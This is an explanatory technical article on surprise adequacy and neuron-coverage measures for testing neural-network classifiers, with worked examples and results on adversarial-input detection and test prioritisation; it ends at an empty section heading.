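# Surprise adequacy and activation-distribution measures for testing neural networks

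## Test adequacy for neural networks and the idea of surprise

Surprise adequacy scores a neural network's test inputs by how much the internal values they produce in the network differ from those the training data produced. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) introduced it as an alternative to the measures that software engineers were then borrowing from ordinary program testing. The word "adequacy" also comes from program testing, where it has a technical meaning.

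### Adequacy in ordinary software

A tester can run only a tiny share of the inputs that a program might meet, so someone has to decide when the testing is sufficient. A test adequacy criterion is a rule for making that decision. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, describes two forms of it. As a stopping rule, the criterion takes a program, its specification and a set of tests, and returns true or false. As a measurement, it returns a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number means more adequate testing. Setting a minimum score turns the measurement into a stopping rule.

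The simplest measurement is statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that at least one test executes. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* (2007) calculates it for a small function of 18 statements that translates web-encoded text into plain characters. A suite of three tests executes 17 of the 18, for a coverage of 0.94. It misses the statement that flags a malformed code, but a single longer test string containing such a code executes all 18.

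Branch coverage is the share of a program's branches, such as the true and false sides of each "if", that the tests take. It can expose omissions that statement coverage cannot. If the programmer forgets the line that copies ordinary characters, the branch that should contain it has no statement to cover, so a suite can reach full statement coverage while taking only 7 of the 8 branches.

The logic behind both is that a test cannot reveal a fault in code it never runs, but running the faulty code does not guarantee that the test will reveal the fault. If the programmer types 6 instead of 16 in the formula that combines two hexadecimal digits, a test whose first digit is 0 runs the faulty line and still gets the right answer. Zhu and colleagues concede that the exact relationship between a criterion and the correctness of the software that passes "remains unclear". Even so, *DeepGauge* (Ma,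 Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a standard, ECSS-E-ST-40C, that requires 100% statement coverage for software at two critical levels.

### Why code coverage says little about a network

A neural network consists of layers of computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum to produce its activation. With inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −0.3, the sum is 0.7. A common function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with 0, so the activation is also 0.7. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of labelled examples.

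The last layer of a classifier produces a probability for each class. For a scanned digit, these might be 0.90 for "7", 0.08 for "1" and 0.02 spread over the other eight digits. The network predicts the class with the highest probability. One minus that probability, 0.10 here, is a simple measure of prediction uncertainty.

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, and the code that does the multiplying is the same for every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured code coverage in *DeepXplore* on fifteen networks, including digit classifiers, photo classifiers, steering systems and malware detectors. Ten randomly picked inputs executed 100% of the code lines in every network. For most of them, one input was enough, so a tester who relied on statement coverage would stop after that input.

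### Counting neurons

The replacement that Pei and colleagues proposed treats neurons as if they were statements. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one input in the suite pushes above a threshold $t$:

$$\mathrm{NC}(X) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \alpha_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in X\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of neurons, $X$ the test suite and $\alpha_n(x)$ the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$. In a toy network of eight neurons, a picture of a red car activates five, so coverage is 5/8 = 0.625. On real networks, high neuron coverage is harder to reach than high code coverage. With a threshold of 0.75, ten inputs covered 26% to 33% of the neurons in the digit classifiers, and at most 1.5% in three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

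There is some evidence that neuron coverage tracks variety in the inputs. In a digit network of 268 neurons, Pei and colleagues found that two images of the same digit shared on average 74 of about 84 active neurons, while images of two different digits shared 46. But neuron coverage counts each neuron separately over the whole suite, so it can miss failures that depend on a combination of neurons. The example Pei and colleagues use to motivate the measure is such a failure. They imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars and fails on a clown, because a "nose" neuron and a "red" neuron are rarely active together. A suite with an ordinary face and a red car gets full credit for both neurons, even though neither image activates them together.

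Ma and colleagues refined the count by running the training set through the network and recording each neuron's lowest and highest activation. They divide the range between these values into $k$ equal sections, and k-multisection neuron coverage is the share of all sections, over all neurons, that the test suite reaches. Each neuron also has two regions outside its range, one below and one above, and neuron boundary coverage is the share of these regions that the suite reaches. Strong neuron activation coverage uses only the upper regions.

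If a neuron's training activations ranged from 0 to 10 and $k = 5$, test activations of 1, 1.5 and 7 cover two of its five sections. An activation of 10.3 covers none of them but covers the neuron's upper region, so it counts towards both boundary coverage and strong activation coverage.

Ma and colleagues used adversarial examples to test whether the refined measures respond to faults. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. For example, a handwritten 7 with a few altered pixels may still look like a 7 to a person, but the network classifies it as a 2. They added 10,000 adversarial versions to the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The table gives the results for one small network, LeNet-4, under two methods of attack.

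| Criterion | Test images only | With JSMA attack | With Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage (k = 10,000) | 39.7% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 9.1% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 13.5% | 27.7% | 13.5% |

Ma and colleagues take the increases as a sign that higher coverage goes with a better chance of finding defects. But the enlarged suites held twice as many images, and coverage can never fall when inputs are added, so some of the rise may come from size alone. A suite of 20,000 ordinary digits would have been a fair control. In the last column, adding 10,000 adversarial images did not change strong activation coverage at all.

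*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) reports early experiments by Li and colleagues on natural rather than adversarial inputs, which found no strong correlation between a test set's structural coverage and the number of its inputs that the network misclassified. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, links a slight dip in publications in 2021 to growing scepticism about coverage criteria, though work picked up again afterwards.

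### Two objections to counting

Kim and colleagues started from more basic complaints, one of which is that counting ignores how far an activation is from those seen in training. If a neuron never went above 10 in training, activations of 10.01 and 400 count equally as covering its upper region. Activations are continuous, but every criterion described so far first turns them into a yes or a no.

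The other complaint is that the criteria cannot compare two individual inputs. A single input gives each neuron one activation, which normally falls into one of the $k$ sections of its training range. The input's k-multisection coverage is therefore $1/k$, or 0.001 when $k$ is 1,000, whatever the image shows. Coverage drops below this only if some activations fall outside their training range, so the more unusual image scores lower. *DeepGini* (2019), a paper on ordering tests for neural networks, likewise notes that almost all single tests have the same k-multisection coverage.

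Plain neuron coverage varies from image to image, but it is unclear why an image that activates 90 neurons should be a better test than one that activates 80. Some images may simply activate more neurons. In *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) attribute this uncertainty to how little is understood about the role of a single neuron. A tester can read a new line of code that a test reaches, but covering one more neuron has no comparable meaning.

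Images are often easy to collect, but somebody has to look at each one and write down the right answer before it can serve as a test. A team that can label only one image in a hundred needs some way to rank them. Coverage can rank an image only by what it adds to the images already chosen, so the image's rank depends on the order in which they were chosen.

### The activation trace and the premise of surprise

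Kim and colleagues keep the activations as numbers. They choose a set of neurons, in practice usually one layer, and record their activations for one input as a vector called the activation trace. If a layer has three neurons with activations 0.7, 0 and 2.1, the trace is (0.7, 0, 2.1). They then run the whole training set through the network, store the traces, and measure how unusual a new input's trace is compared with them. Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) uses the estimated density of training traces around the new one, distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) uses distances to the nearest training traces, and Mahalanobis-distance surprise adequacy (MDSA) uses the distance from the average trace, scaled by how the traces vary.

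For a classifier, surprise measures usually compare a new input only with training inputs that the network puts in the same class. An image may look ordinary compared with the whole training set and still be a very odd "7".

Recording a trace takes almost no extra computation, since the network computes the activations anyway. Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that the traces over all neurons capture what the network does. Even if they are right, that assumption does not cover a score computed from only one layer.

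The method assumes that a good test input should be "sufficiently but not overtly surprising" compared with the training data. The network probably handles inputs that closely resemble the training data well, so testing them is unlikely to reveal faults. Inputs from a different source or distribution than the training data are called out-of-distribution, and some do not belong to the task at all. Kim and colleagues give the extreme example of a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animal photographs. The sign may be very surprising, but the classifier has no correct answer to give, so its mistake would teach the tester little.

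The "sufficiently" half of the premise is easier to check than the "not overtly" half. It rests on the claim that networks make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, which anyone with labelled data can test. The "not overtly" half needs an upper limit on surprise, but the score has no maximum in theory, so Kim and colleagues set the limit by hand in their 2018 experiments. For the likelihood-based score, they chose 2,000 for a digit classifier, 100 for a classifier of small photographs and 5 for one of the steering networks.

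### Three jobs for one score

Researchers have since used surprise for three different purposes, and much confusion comes from treating evidence that it works for one as evidence that it works for the others.

One use of these measures is to detect unusual inputs, such as adversarial or out-of-distribution ones. Detection performance is usually measured by AUC-ROC, which is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, according to the lecture slides for Introduction to Machine Learning. Suppose two adversarial images score 5 and 2, and two ordinary images score 1 and 3. The adversarial image has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

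Kim and colleagues used DSA over all neurons and got values between 0.97 and 0.99 for five kinds of attack on MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the values ranged from 0.72 to 0.93. LSA from the last hidden layer of the digit network fell below chance, to 0.38, against the Carlini–Wagner attack, because those adversarial images were on the whole less surprising than the ordinary ones.

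Test prioritization is a different task, which aims to find the inputs that the model gets wrong. The tester orders unlabelled inputs so that the likely mistakes come first, then labels them in that order until the labelling budget runs out. The positive cases are now misclassified inputs, whatever their source. Kim and colleagues also gave evidence that surprise can help with this task. When they built up sets of ordinary test images from the least surprising to the most, accuracy fell as more surprising images were added.

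An adequacy criterion is meant to judge a whole test suite. For this purpose, "Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy" introduced surprise coverage, which divides the range of the surprise score into equal intervals and measures the share that contain at least one input from the suite. Like k-multisection coverage, it counts intervals. A single input falls in at most one of them, so surprise coverage is no better than k-multisection coverage at distinguishing two individual inputs, and only the underlying score can do that.

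A score could serve one of these purposes and fail at another. The network may misclassify a sloppy digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 even if its trace is close to many training traces. It may also correctly classify a neat 4 on a patterned background even if that input is highly surprising. A test suite could have inputs in every interval of the score without including any that the network misclassifies.

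Experiments with adversarial examples are especially hard to interpret because the attacker alters each image until the model misclassifies it, so the altered images and the misclassified images are largely the same. A high AUC-ROC on such data could mean that the score detects the alteration, the error, or both. Only a test on natural errors can separate these explanations. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues listed the relationship between adversarial examples, natural errors and surprise as a question for future work.

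## Scoring novelty by the estimated density of activations

Kim and colleagues define likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) as the negative logarithm of the estimated density at the new trace, so traces in sparser regions get higher scores.

### One neuron, four training images

Suppose the chosen layer has a single neuron, and its activations for four training images are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. A histogram would show where these values lie, but its height jumps at the edge of every bar. Kernel density estimation (KDE) gives a smooth curve instead. It places a small bump, the kernel, on each training value and averages the bumps. With bell-shaped Gaussian bumps, the estimated density at an activation $a$ is

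$$\hat f(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{h\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(a-a_i)^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

where $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the training values. The bandwidth $h$ sets how wide each bump is.

Two new images produce activations of 1.05 and 1.5. The first lies in the middle of the training values, and the second is 0.3 above the highest. The table gives the density and the score, $-\ln \hat f(a)$, for two bandwidths.

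| Bandwidth | Density at 1.05 | LSA at 1.05 | Density at 1.5 | LSA at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.41 | −0.88 | 0.0114 | 4.47 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | −0.22 | 0.466 | 0.76 |

Some scores are negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. The area under the whole density curve is 1, so a curve that covers a range much narrower than 1 has to rise above 1 somewhere. The logarithm of the density is positive there, so the score, which is minus that logarithm, is negative.

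A score of 0 therefore has no special meaning. With one neuron, multiplying every activation and the bandwidth by ten would cut the density to a tenth and raise every score by ln 10, or 2.30, although no input had become more unusual. With 100 neurons, the scores would rise by 230. Comparing LSA values between networks or layers therefore makes little sense. Even within one classifier, a class with tightly packed traces has higher densities, so its typical members can score lower than those of a class whose traces are more spread out.

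The wider bandwidth shrinks the gap between the two images from 5.35 to 0.98, but 1.5 remains the more surprising activation. A wider bandwidth can also reverse the order. For example, the training activations might be 0 and 2, and the new ones 1 and 2.5. With a bandwidth of 0.2, the activation of 1 is far more surprising than 2.5 (11.8 against 3.1). With a bandwidth of 1, the two bumps around the training activations merge, and 2.5 becomes the more surprising one (1.7 against 1.4).

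### From one neuron to a layer

For a real classifier, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a layer and record the trace of every training input. Kim and colleagues found LSA over all neurons infeasible because of lost numerical precision, and their digit network had only 320 neurons. The choice of layer can change the results a great deal.
2. Drop the neurons whose activations hardly vary. The default is to drop those with a variance below $10^{-5}$.
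3. Take the training inputs that the network puts in the same class as the new input, and fit a KDE to their traces.
4. Evaluate the density at the new trace and take the negative logarithm.

Writing $\alpha(x)$ for the trace of input $x$ over the $d$ remaining neurons, and $T_c$ for the training inputs that the network assigns to class $c$, the score is

$$\mathrm{LSA}(x)=-\log\left(\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{x_i\in T_c}K_H\big(\alpha(x)-\alpha(x_i)\big)\right)$$

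$$K_H(u)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^d\det H}}\exp\left(-\tfrac12\,u^{\top}H^{-1}u\right)$$

The bandwidth is now a matrix $H$, which sets the width of the bump in every direction. For a steering network, which has no classes, the sum runs over all training inputs.

Kim and colleagues drop low-variance neurons to save computation and because they expect such neurons to contribute little information. But the filter can remove a neuron that was silent for every "7" in training and then fires strongly on a new "7", which is a change a surprise score should detect.

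### Scott's rule

Kim and colleagues set the bandwidth by Scott's rule, which is also the default in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. The rule multiplies the covariance matrix of the training traces, $\Sigma$, by the square of a factor $s$:

$$H=s^2\,\Sigma,\qquad s=n^{-1/(d+4)}$$

For the four activations above, the standard deviation is 0.129 and the factor is $4^{-1/5}=0.758$, so the bandwidth is 0.098. The first row of the table is therefore close to what the rule produces.

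The bumps get narrower with more data and wider with more neurons. Each digit in MNIST has roughly 5,000 training images. For 5,000 traces, the factor is 0.18 with one neuron and 0.93 with 120 neurons. At 120 neurons, each bump is almost as wide, in every direction, as the whole class. If the traces for the digit 7 form two groups because some people write it with a crossbar and others without, bumps that wide will mostly smooth away the gap between the groups. SciPy's developers warn that their estimator tends to oversmooth data with more than one peak.

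The rule of thumb sets the bandwidth using only the number of traces, the number of neurons and the covariance. A tester could instead choose the bandwidth that makes the training data most likely, leaving each trace out of the density estimate used to score it. Otherwise the best bandwidth would always be zero, which puts an infinitely tall spike on every training trace.

### The detector behind LSA

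Kim and colleagues describe LSA as an extension of the adversarial-example detector in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017). That paper starts from the idea that the natural images of a class fill only a thin region of the space of all possible images. An attacker who alters a 7 until the network classifies it as a 2 has probably pushed it out of the region of 7s without moving it into the region of 2s. If so, few training images of 2s should lie near it.

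They measured this in the last hidden layer, where they expected the regions to have a simpler shape than in the raw pixels. Their detector applies a threshold to the negative log of a Gaussian kernel density for the predicted class. This score is nearly the same as LSA, but it uses one bandwidth for all directions instead of a bandwidth matrix, and it groups the training images by their true label instead of the network's prediction.

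Feinman and colleagues tracked the density of a few digits through the steps of an attack. The density fell under the original class and rose under the wrong class, and the two curves usually crossed near the step where the prediction changed. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack lowered the density for 92% of the images, while FGSM, which changes the image in a single step, lowered it for only 70%.

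They also knew that density would miss an adversarial image very close to genuine members of the wrong class. To catch such images, they ran the network 50 times with random neurons switched off and measured how much its outputs varied. The two measures can disagree sharply. On CIFAR-10, the BIM-B attack, which keeps altering an image long after the network first gets it wrong, raised this variation for only 4% of images but lowered the density for 99%.

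A classifier that used both measures reached an AUC-ROC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The negative cases included images with random noise of the same size as the attack, so the detector could not succeed just by noticing that an image had changed. These scores are higher than either measure achieved alone, and LSA uses only the density. Carlini and Wagner (2017) later found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that detectors of this kind are weak against attackers who know about them.

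### Too many neurons for the data

A density estimate depends on having training points near the activation being scored, and in a layer with many neurons there are hardly any. *The curse of dimensionality*, a set of statistics notes, lists the sample sizes that guarantee the same limit on a KDE's error: 100 points in one dimension, 631 in three and 63,096 in eight. Each added dimension multiplies the number by about 2.5, so a layer of 64 neurons would require around $10^{27}$ points. By comparison, CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, has 500 training images per class.

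That calculation is too pessimistic if the activations do not fill all 64 dimensions. *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates* works through a density estimate in ten dimensions and attributes the difficulty as much to "lack of full rank" as to sparse data. Data lack full rank when they vary in fewer directions than there are variables. If the 64 neurons mostly rise and fall together in a dozen patterns, the density is in principle much easier to estimate, but the standard formula then has a different problem, described below.

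In 2023, Kim and colleagues tested how many neurons LSA needs. They took a 128-neuron layer of a digit network, gradually raised the variance threshold, and measured how well a small classifier trained on LSA scores detected adversarial images. These are the AUC-ROC values for three of their five attacks.

| Variance threshold | Neurons kept | FGSM | BIM-B | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
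| None | 128 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 120 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 111 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 70 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 4 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Dropping almost half the neurons slightly improved the results against FGSM and BIM-B. With only four neurons, the score against FGSM was still 0.84.

The 0.34 in the last column is probably an artefact of the classifier learning opposite directions in different rows. It occurs at the default threshold, and a setting that differs by only eight neurons gives 0.69. A simple classifier trained on one score can only keep the score's order or reverse it, and reversing 0.34 gives 0.66, in line with the rows around it. If the direction does vary, a tester who assumed that more surprising inputs are more likely to be adversarial could have been wrong about this attack in most of the rows.

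The same threshold can keep very different numbers of neurons in different networks. A threshold of $10^{-2}$ keeps 4 of 128 neurons in the digit network and 127 of 128 in the house-number network, because the second network's activations vary more.

A poor density estimate can still give a useful ranking. *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026) uses the same negative log density as a general anomaly score. In one of its experiments, 1,000 values were drawn from a normal distribution and scored with a density whose tails were too heavy. Tail probabilities computed directly from that density were far too large, but those estimated from each score's rank among the observed scores were close to the true values.

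This experiment supports using LSA to order inputs, but not to measure how likely they are. Its support is weak for a layer of 120 neurons, because the true and assumed densities in the experiment both fall steadily on either side of zero and therefore put the values in the same order. In many dimensions, a wrong density can easily get the order wrong too.

### When the fit crashes

The kernel formula uses the inverse of $H$ and divides by the square root of the determinant of $H$. If the training traces do not vary at all in some direction, the determinant is zero and the inverse does not exist, so the formula cannot be evaluated. Rounding errors can cause the same failure when the variation is tiny.

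The covariance matrix of the activations becomes singular if a neuron outputs 0 for every image of a class, or if two neurons' outputs are perfectly correlated. The variance filter removes the constant neuron but not the correlated pair, since each of the two may vary a lot. A tester who fits one density per class also has to check the variance within each class, because a neuron that is active for other digits may output 0 for every "1".

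The LSA computation can also fail when there are too few traces. Kim and colleagues got no valid numbers on CIFAR-100 when they used a random 10% of the training data, because that left about 50 traces per class for 64 neurons, and 50 points can vary in at most 49 directions. The computation worked with 30% of the data, or about 150 traces per class. The fit also failed on ImageNet with a 10% sample.

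In the notes to their code, Kim, Feldt and Yoo tell users who get an error about invalid or infinite values to raise the variance threshold. In the 2023 study, the fit worked without any threshold on the full training set of each of the four smaller image collections, but it failed on ImageNet even with the default threshold. SciPy's developers suggest a more general remedy: running a principal component analysis first. This replaces the original variables with fewer combinations that capture most of the variation, so it can handle the matched pair as well as the silent neuron.

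An LSA of 2,000, the upper limit that Kim and colleagues set for digits, corresponds to a density of about $10^{-869}$, but ordinary 64-bit arithmetic cannot hold a positive number much below $10^{-324}$. A program that computes the density first and then takes its logarithm will get the logarithm of zero, so the calculation has to use logarithms throughout. SciPy has a separate function for this.

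### The cost of comparing every trace

The sum in the LSA formula has one term for every training trace in the class, so all of those traces must be kept and can't be replaced by a summary computed in advance. Scoring 10,000 test digits against about 5,000 traces each takes about 50 million comparisons, and it would take ten times as many if the traces weren't split by class.

On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs, the computation took Kim and colleagues 16,276 seconds, or about four and a half hours. Running the training images through the network took 67% of that time, and everything else, including the density estimates, took about an hour and a half.

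Using only part of the training set reduces computation, but Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) argue in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* that for LSA the sample has to be random. Removing near-duplicates would lower the density where the traces are most crowded, which defeats the purpose of estimating it. Outliers don't need to be removed, since they lie in regions of low density.

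### Repairs, and a default of zero

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared LSA with many other ways of ordering tests, and needed a version that would not crash. Earlier implementers had mostly avoided crashes by choosing a layer with few neurons and filtering by variance. Weiss and Tonella kept the variance threshold and also let the user set how many neurons to use, starting with those that vary most. A fixed number is easier to control than a threshold whose effect depends on the scale of the activations.

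They also add a small number $\varepsilon$ to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix. Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1 and are perfectly correlated. Their covariance matrix has a determinant of $1\times1-1\times1=0$, so it has no inverse. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the determinant becomes $1.01^2-1=0.0201$, and the matrix has an inverse.

Weiss and Tonella choose $\varepsilon$ automatically and aim to keep the distortion small, which it should be for inputs that resemble the training data. For inputs that depart from the pattern in the training traces, the size of the surprise can depend mostly on $\varepsilon$, a constant added to prevent a crash. In the two-neuron example, suppose a new trace lies at a distance of 1 from the line that contains all the training traces. If the adjusted matrix serves directly as $H$, that departure adds about 50 to the score when $\varepsilon$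 is 0.01 and about 500 when it is 0.001.

If the fit still fails, which Weiss and Tonella describe as very rare, their program returns a surprise of 0. This keeps a long experiment running, but 0 is an ordinary LSA value and can fall anywhere in a ranking. Suppose the fit fails for the class "7", and three inputs from other classes score 40, −90 and −150. Every input that the network classifies as a 7 scores 0. Ranked from most to least surprising, all the 7s come after the input at 40 and before the other two, in no meaningful order among themselves.

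When the density fit for a class fails, its inputs all score zero, and their place in the ranking depends on the network. The LSA ranges that Kim and colleagues set by hand in 2023 give a rough idea of where they would fall. For the house-number classifier, the range is 0 to 2,500, so these inputs would go to the bottom of the list, and a tester with a limited budget might never label them. For CIFAR-10, the range is −200 to 400, so they would rank ahead of every input with a negative score. A steering network has only one density for all inputs, so a failed fit leaves no ranking at all. Returning "not available" would be safer than returning zeros. With the current default, checking the output for a run of exact zeros can help reveal a failed fit.

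*MetaSel* (2025), which covers test selection for networks retrained for a new task, still included LSA among its comparison methods. However, in *Surprise Adequacy*, the documentation for their dnn-tip software, Weiss and Tonella call the density estimate "not numerically stable". They suggest that users may be better off with the Mahalanobis score, which they describe as faster and similar in its results.

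## Scoring novelty by distance to the nearest training activations

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) does without a density estimate, so there is no bandwidth to choose and no covariance matrix to invert. It uses only the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between activation traces. Kim and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. Take the class that the network predicts for the new input. Among the training inputs that the network puts in that class, find the one whose trace is nearest to the new trace. This is the reference trace.
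2. From the reference trace, find the nearest trace among the training inputs that the network puts in any other class.
3. Divide the first distance by the second.

With $x_a$ for the training input behind the reference trace and $x_b$ for the one found in step 2, the score is

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x)=\frac{\lVert\alpha(x)-\alpha(x_a)\rVert}{\lVert\alpha(x_a)-\alpha(x_b)\rVert}$$

Suppose a new "7" lies at a distance of 3 from the nearest training 7, and that training 7 lies 12 away from the nearest training image of another digit. The score is the first distance divided by the second, 3/12 = 0.25. If the other digit were only 2 away from the training 7, the same new image would score 3/2 = 1.5.

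Multiplying every activation by ten would shift every LSA value but leave DSA unchanged, because DSA is a ratio of distances. A neuron whose activations are in the hundreds still affects DSA more than one whose activations stay below 1, because Euclidean distance does not rescale each neuron's activations.

### Why it needs classes

Kim and colleagues use DSA only for classifiers, because a network that predicts a steering angle has no "other class" for step 2. They argue that without class boundaries, a trace can be far from another training trace and still lie in a crowded region. This is true of a training trace picked at random but not of the nearest one, because a trace whose nearest neighbour is far away is not in a crowded region. The real difficulty is that without classes there is no reference distance, so nobody can tell whether a distance of 3 is large.

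Dividing the angles into bands would create artificial classes. If one band ended at 5 degrees, training images at 4.9 and 5.1 degrees would fall into different classes despite having almost the same trace. The second distance would then be close to zero, so ordinary new images nearby would get very high scores.

### Two inputs with the same score

Kim and colleagues argue that comparing the two distances gives "a sense of how close to the class boundary the new inputs are". They repeat the claim in their 2023 article, and *MetaSel* also describes DSA as favouring inputs near decision boundaries. A small example shows that the claim is only partly right.

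Suppose a layer has two neurons. Class A has training traces at (0,0) and (1,0), and class B has one at (4,0). Two new inputs have traces at (1,2) and (3,0), and the network predicts A for both. The nearest A trace to each input is (1,0), at a distance of 2, and the nearest B trace to (1,0) is 3 away. Both inputs therefore score 2/3, the ratio of these distances, even though (3,0) is only 1 away from the B trace and (1,2) is about 3.6 away.

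The score does not depend on the direction from the reference trace to the new input. Every trace at a distance of 2 from (1,0) scores 2/3, as long as (1,0) is its nearest A trace. The second distance starts from the reference trace, so it measures how close that training input is to another class, rather than how close the new input is.

A low score gives some information about other classes. Call the first distance $a$ and the second $b$. By the triangle inequality, every trace of another class is at least $b-a$ away from the new input. If DSA is below 1/2, then $b-a$ is larger than $a$, so the training trace nearest to the new input must belong to the predicted class. A high score gives no such guarantee, because the input may lie toward another class or away from all of them.

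Even then, distances to training traces are only a proxy for the network's decision boundary. For example, the trace at (3,0) is nearer to B than to A, yet the network predicts A. *ADEPT* (2026), a toolkit of several adequacy measures, includes both DSA and a separate criterion, deep boundary coverage, which measures how test inputs cover the decision boundaries.

### Measuring from the new input instead

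The obvious fix is to measure both distances from the new input. In the example, (1,2) then scores 0.55 and (3,0) scores 2.0. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) gives this version as the definition of DSA and attributes it to Kim and colleagues. Published "DSA" results may therefore not all use the same formula.

*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018), from a separate group at Google and Stanford, had already used nearly the inverse of this ratio. Its trust score divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class. A value below 1 means that another class is nearer than the predicted one. The two example inputs get 1.8 and 0.5, so only the second would raise suspicion.

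*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) gives a real example of this. A network trained only on the digits 0 to 5 classified an 8 as a 3, although its representation of the 8 was closer to the 2s than to the 3s. The original DSA cannot detect this mismatch because it does not measure the distance from the 8 to the 2s.

Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, tested whether the repair makes a difference in practice. They compared the original score with three modified versions, all measuring from the new input. One uses the nearest trace of each class, another uses class averages, and the third uses the average of a small neighbourhood, for example 20 traces. The table gives the AUC-ROC for finding misclassified inputs. The first two columns use the last layer of a digit classifier and of a network that inspects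 photographs of metal castings for defects. The other two columns are for attacked digits.

| Version | Digits | Castings | FGSM attack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DSA | 0.976 | 0.799 | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Nearest traces, from the new input | 0.983 | 0.800 | 0.880 | 0.893 |
| Class averages, from the new input | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.881 | 0.851 |
| Neighbourhood averages, from the new input | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.923 | 0.967 |

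Changing only the starting point helped a little on digits and made no real difference on castings. The triangle inequality may explain why. An input with a DSA of 0.1 must score between 0.09 and 0.11 on the repaired ratio, while one with a DSA of 2/3 can score anywhere from 0.4 to 2. The repair therefore mostly changes the order of inputs that already had high DSA.

Averaging over a neighbourhood brought a larger gain. The casting figures call for some caution because that network misclassified only about 15 of its 715 test images, and the digit network about 83 of 10,000.

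### One stray training trace

Averaging probably helps because the original score depends on just two training points, so one stray training trace can change an input's score even though the input's own trace stays the same. In the example, adding a stray A trace at (1,1.9) gives the input at (1,2) a neighbour 0.1 away and lowers its score from 0.67 to 0.03. Adding a stray B trace at (1,−0.5) instead reduces the second distance from 3 to 0.5 and raises the scores of both new inputs from 0.67 to 4.

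Weiss and colleagues describe the first of these problems, in which an input close to a noisy training point looks unsurprising when it should not. Ouyang and colleagues make the same point about rare inputs that happen to come in pairs, one in the training set and one in the test set.

Jiang and colleagues remove stray training points before computing any trust score. They drop the points farthest from their tenth-nearest neighbour in the same class. It is unclear how much this step helps, because they skipped it on larger datasets and still got reasonable results. Weiss and colleagues similarly kept only the least surprising training traces for DSA. This did not improve detection on MNIST, though MNIST is a clean dataset with few strays to remove.

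### Detecting attacks with all neurons

Unlike LSA, DSA still works when the trace includes every neuron in the network. Kim and colleagues used all 320 neurons of their digit classifier and all 2,208 of their CIFAR-10 classifier to detect adversarial examples. For each of five attacks, they altered all 10,000 test images. They then trained a simple classifier on the scores of 1,000 original and 1,000 altered images, and tested it on the remaining 9,000 of each. These are the AUC-ROC values:

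| Dataset | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.768 | 0.729 | 0.717 | 0.890 | 0.928 |

DSA does very well on MNIST, even without pooling all the neurons. In the last hidden layer, where LSA did worse than chance against the Carlini–Wagner attack, DSA reached 0.99. On CIFAR-10, the best single layer beat the full set of neurons against four of the five attacks.

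Part of the drop on CIFAR-10 may come from the experimental set-up. The CIFAR-10 network classifies only 82% of ordinary test images correctly, so it misclassifies about 1,600 of the 9,000 "normal" images. Misclassified images tend to get high scores, and if these do, they count against the detector even though a tester would want to find them. The digit network misclassifies only about 60 of every 9,000 images.

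Weiss and colleagues partly reproduced the MNIST result with a different network, which they trained 100 times. DSA averaged 0.97 against FGSM, but only 0.84 on digits with more realistic damage, such as altered contrast or extra marks. LSA averaged 0.92 and 0.78 on the same tasks. The lower DSA figure is probably the better guide to performance in deployment, where bad lighting is more common than attacks.

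### The cost of two searches

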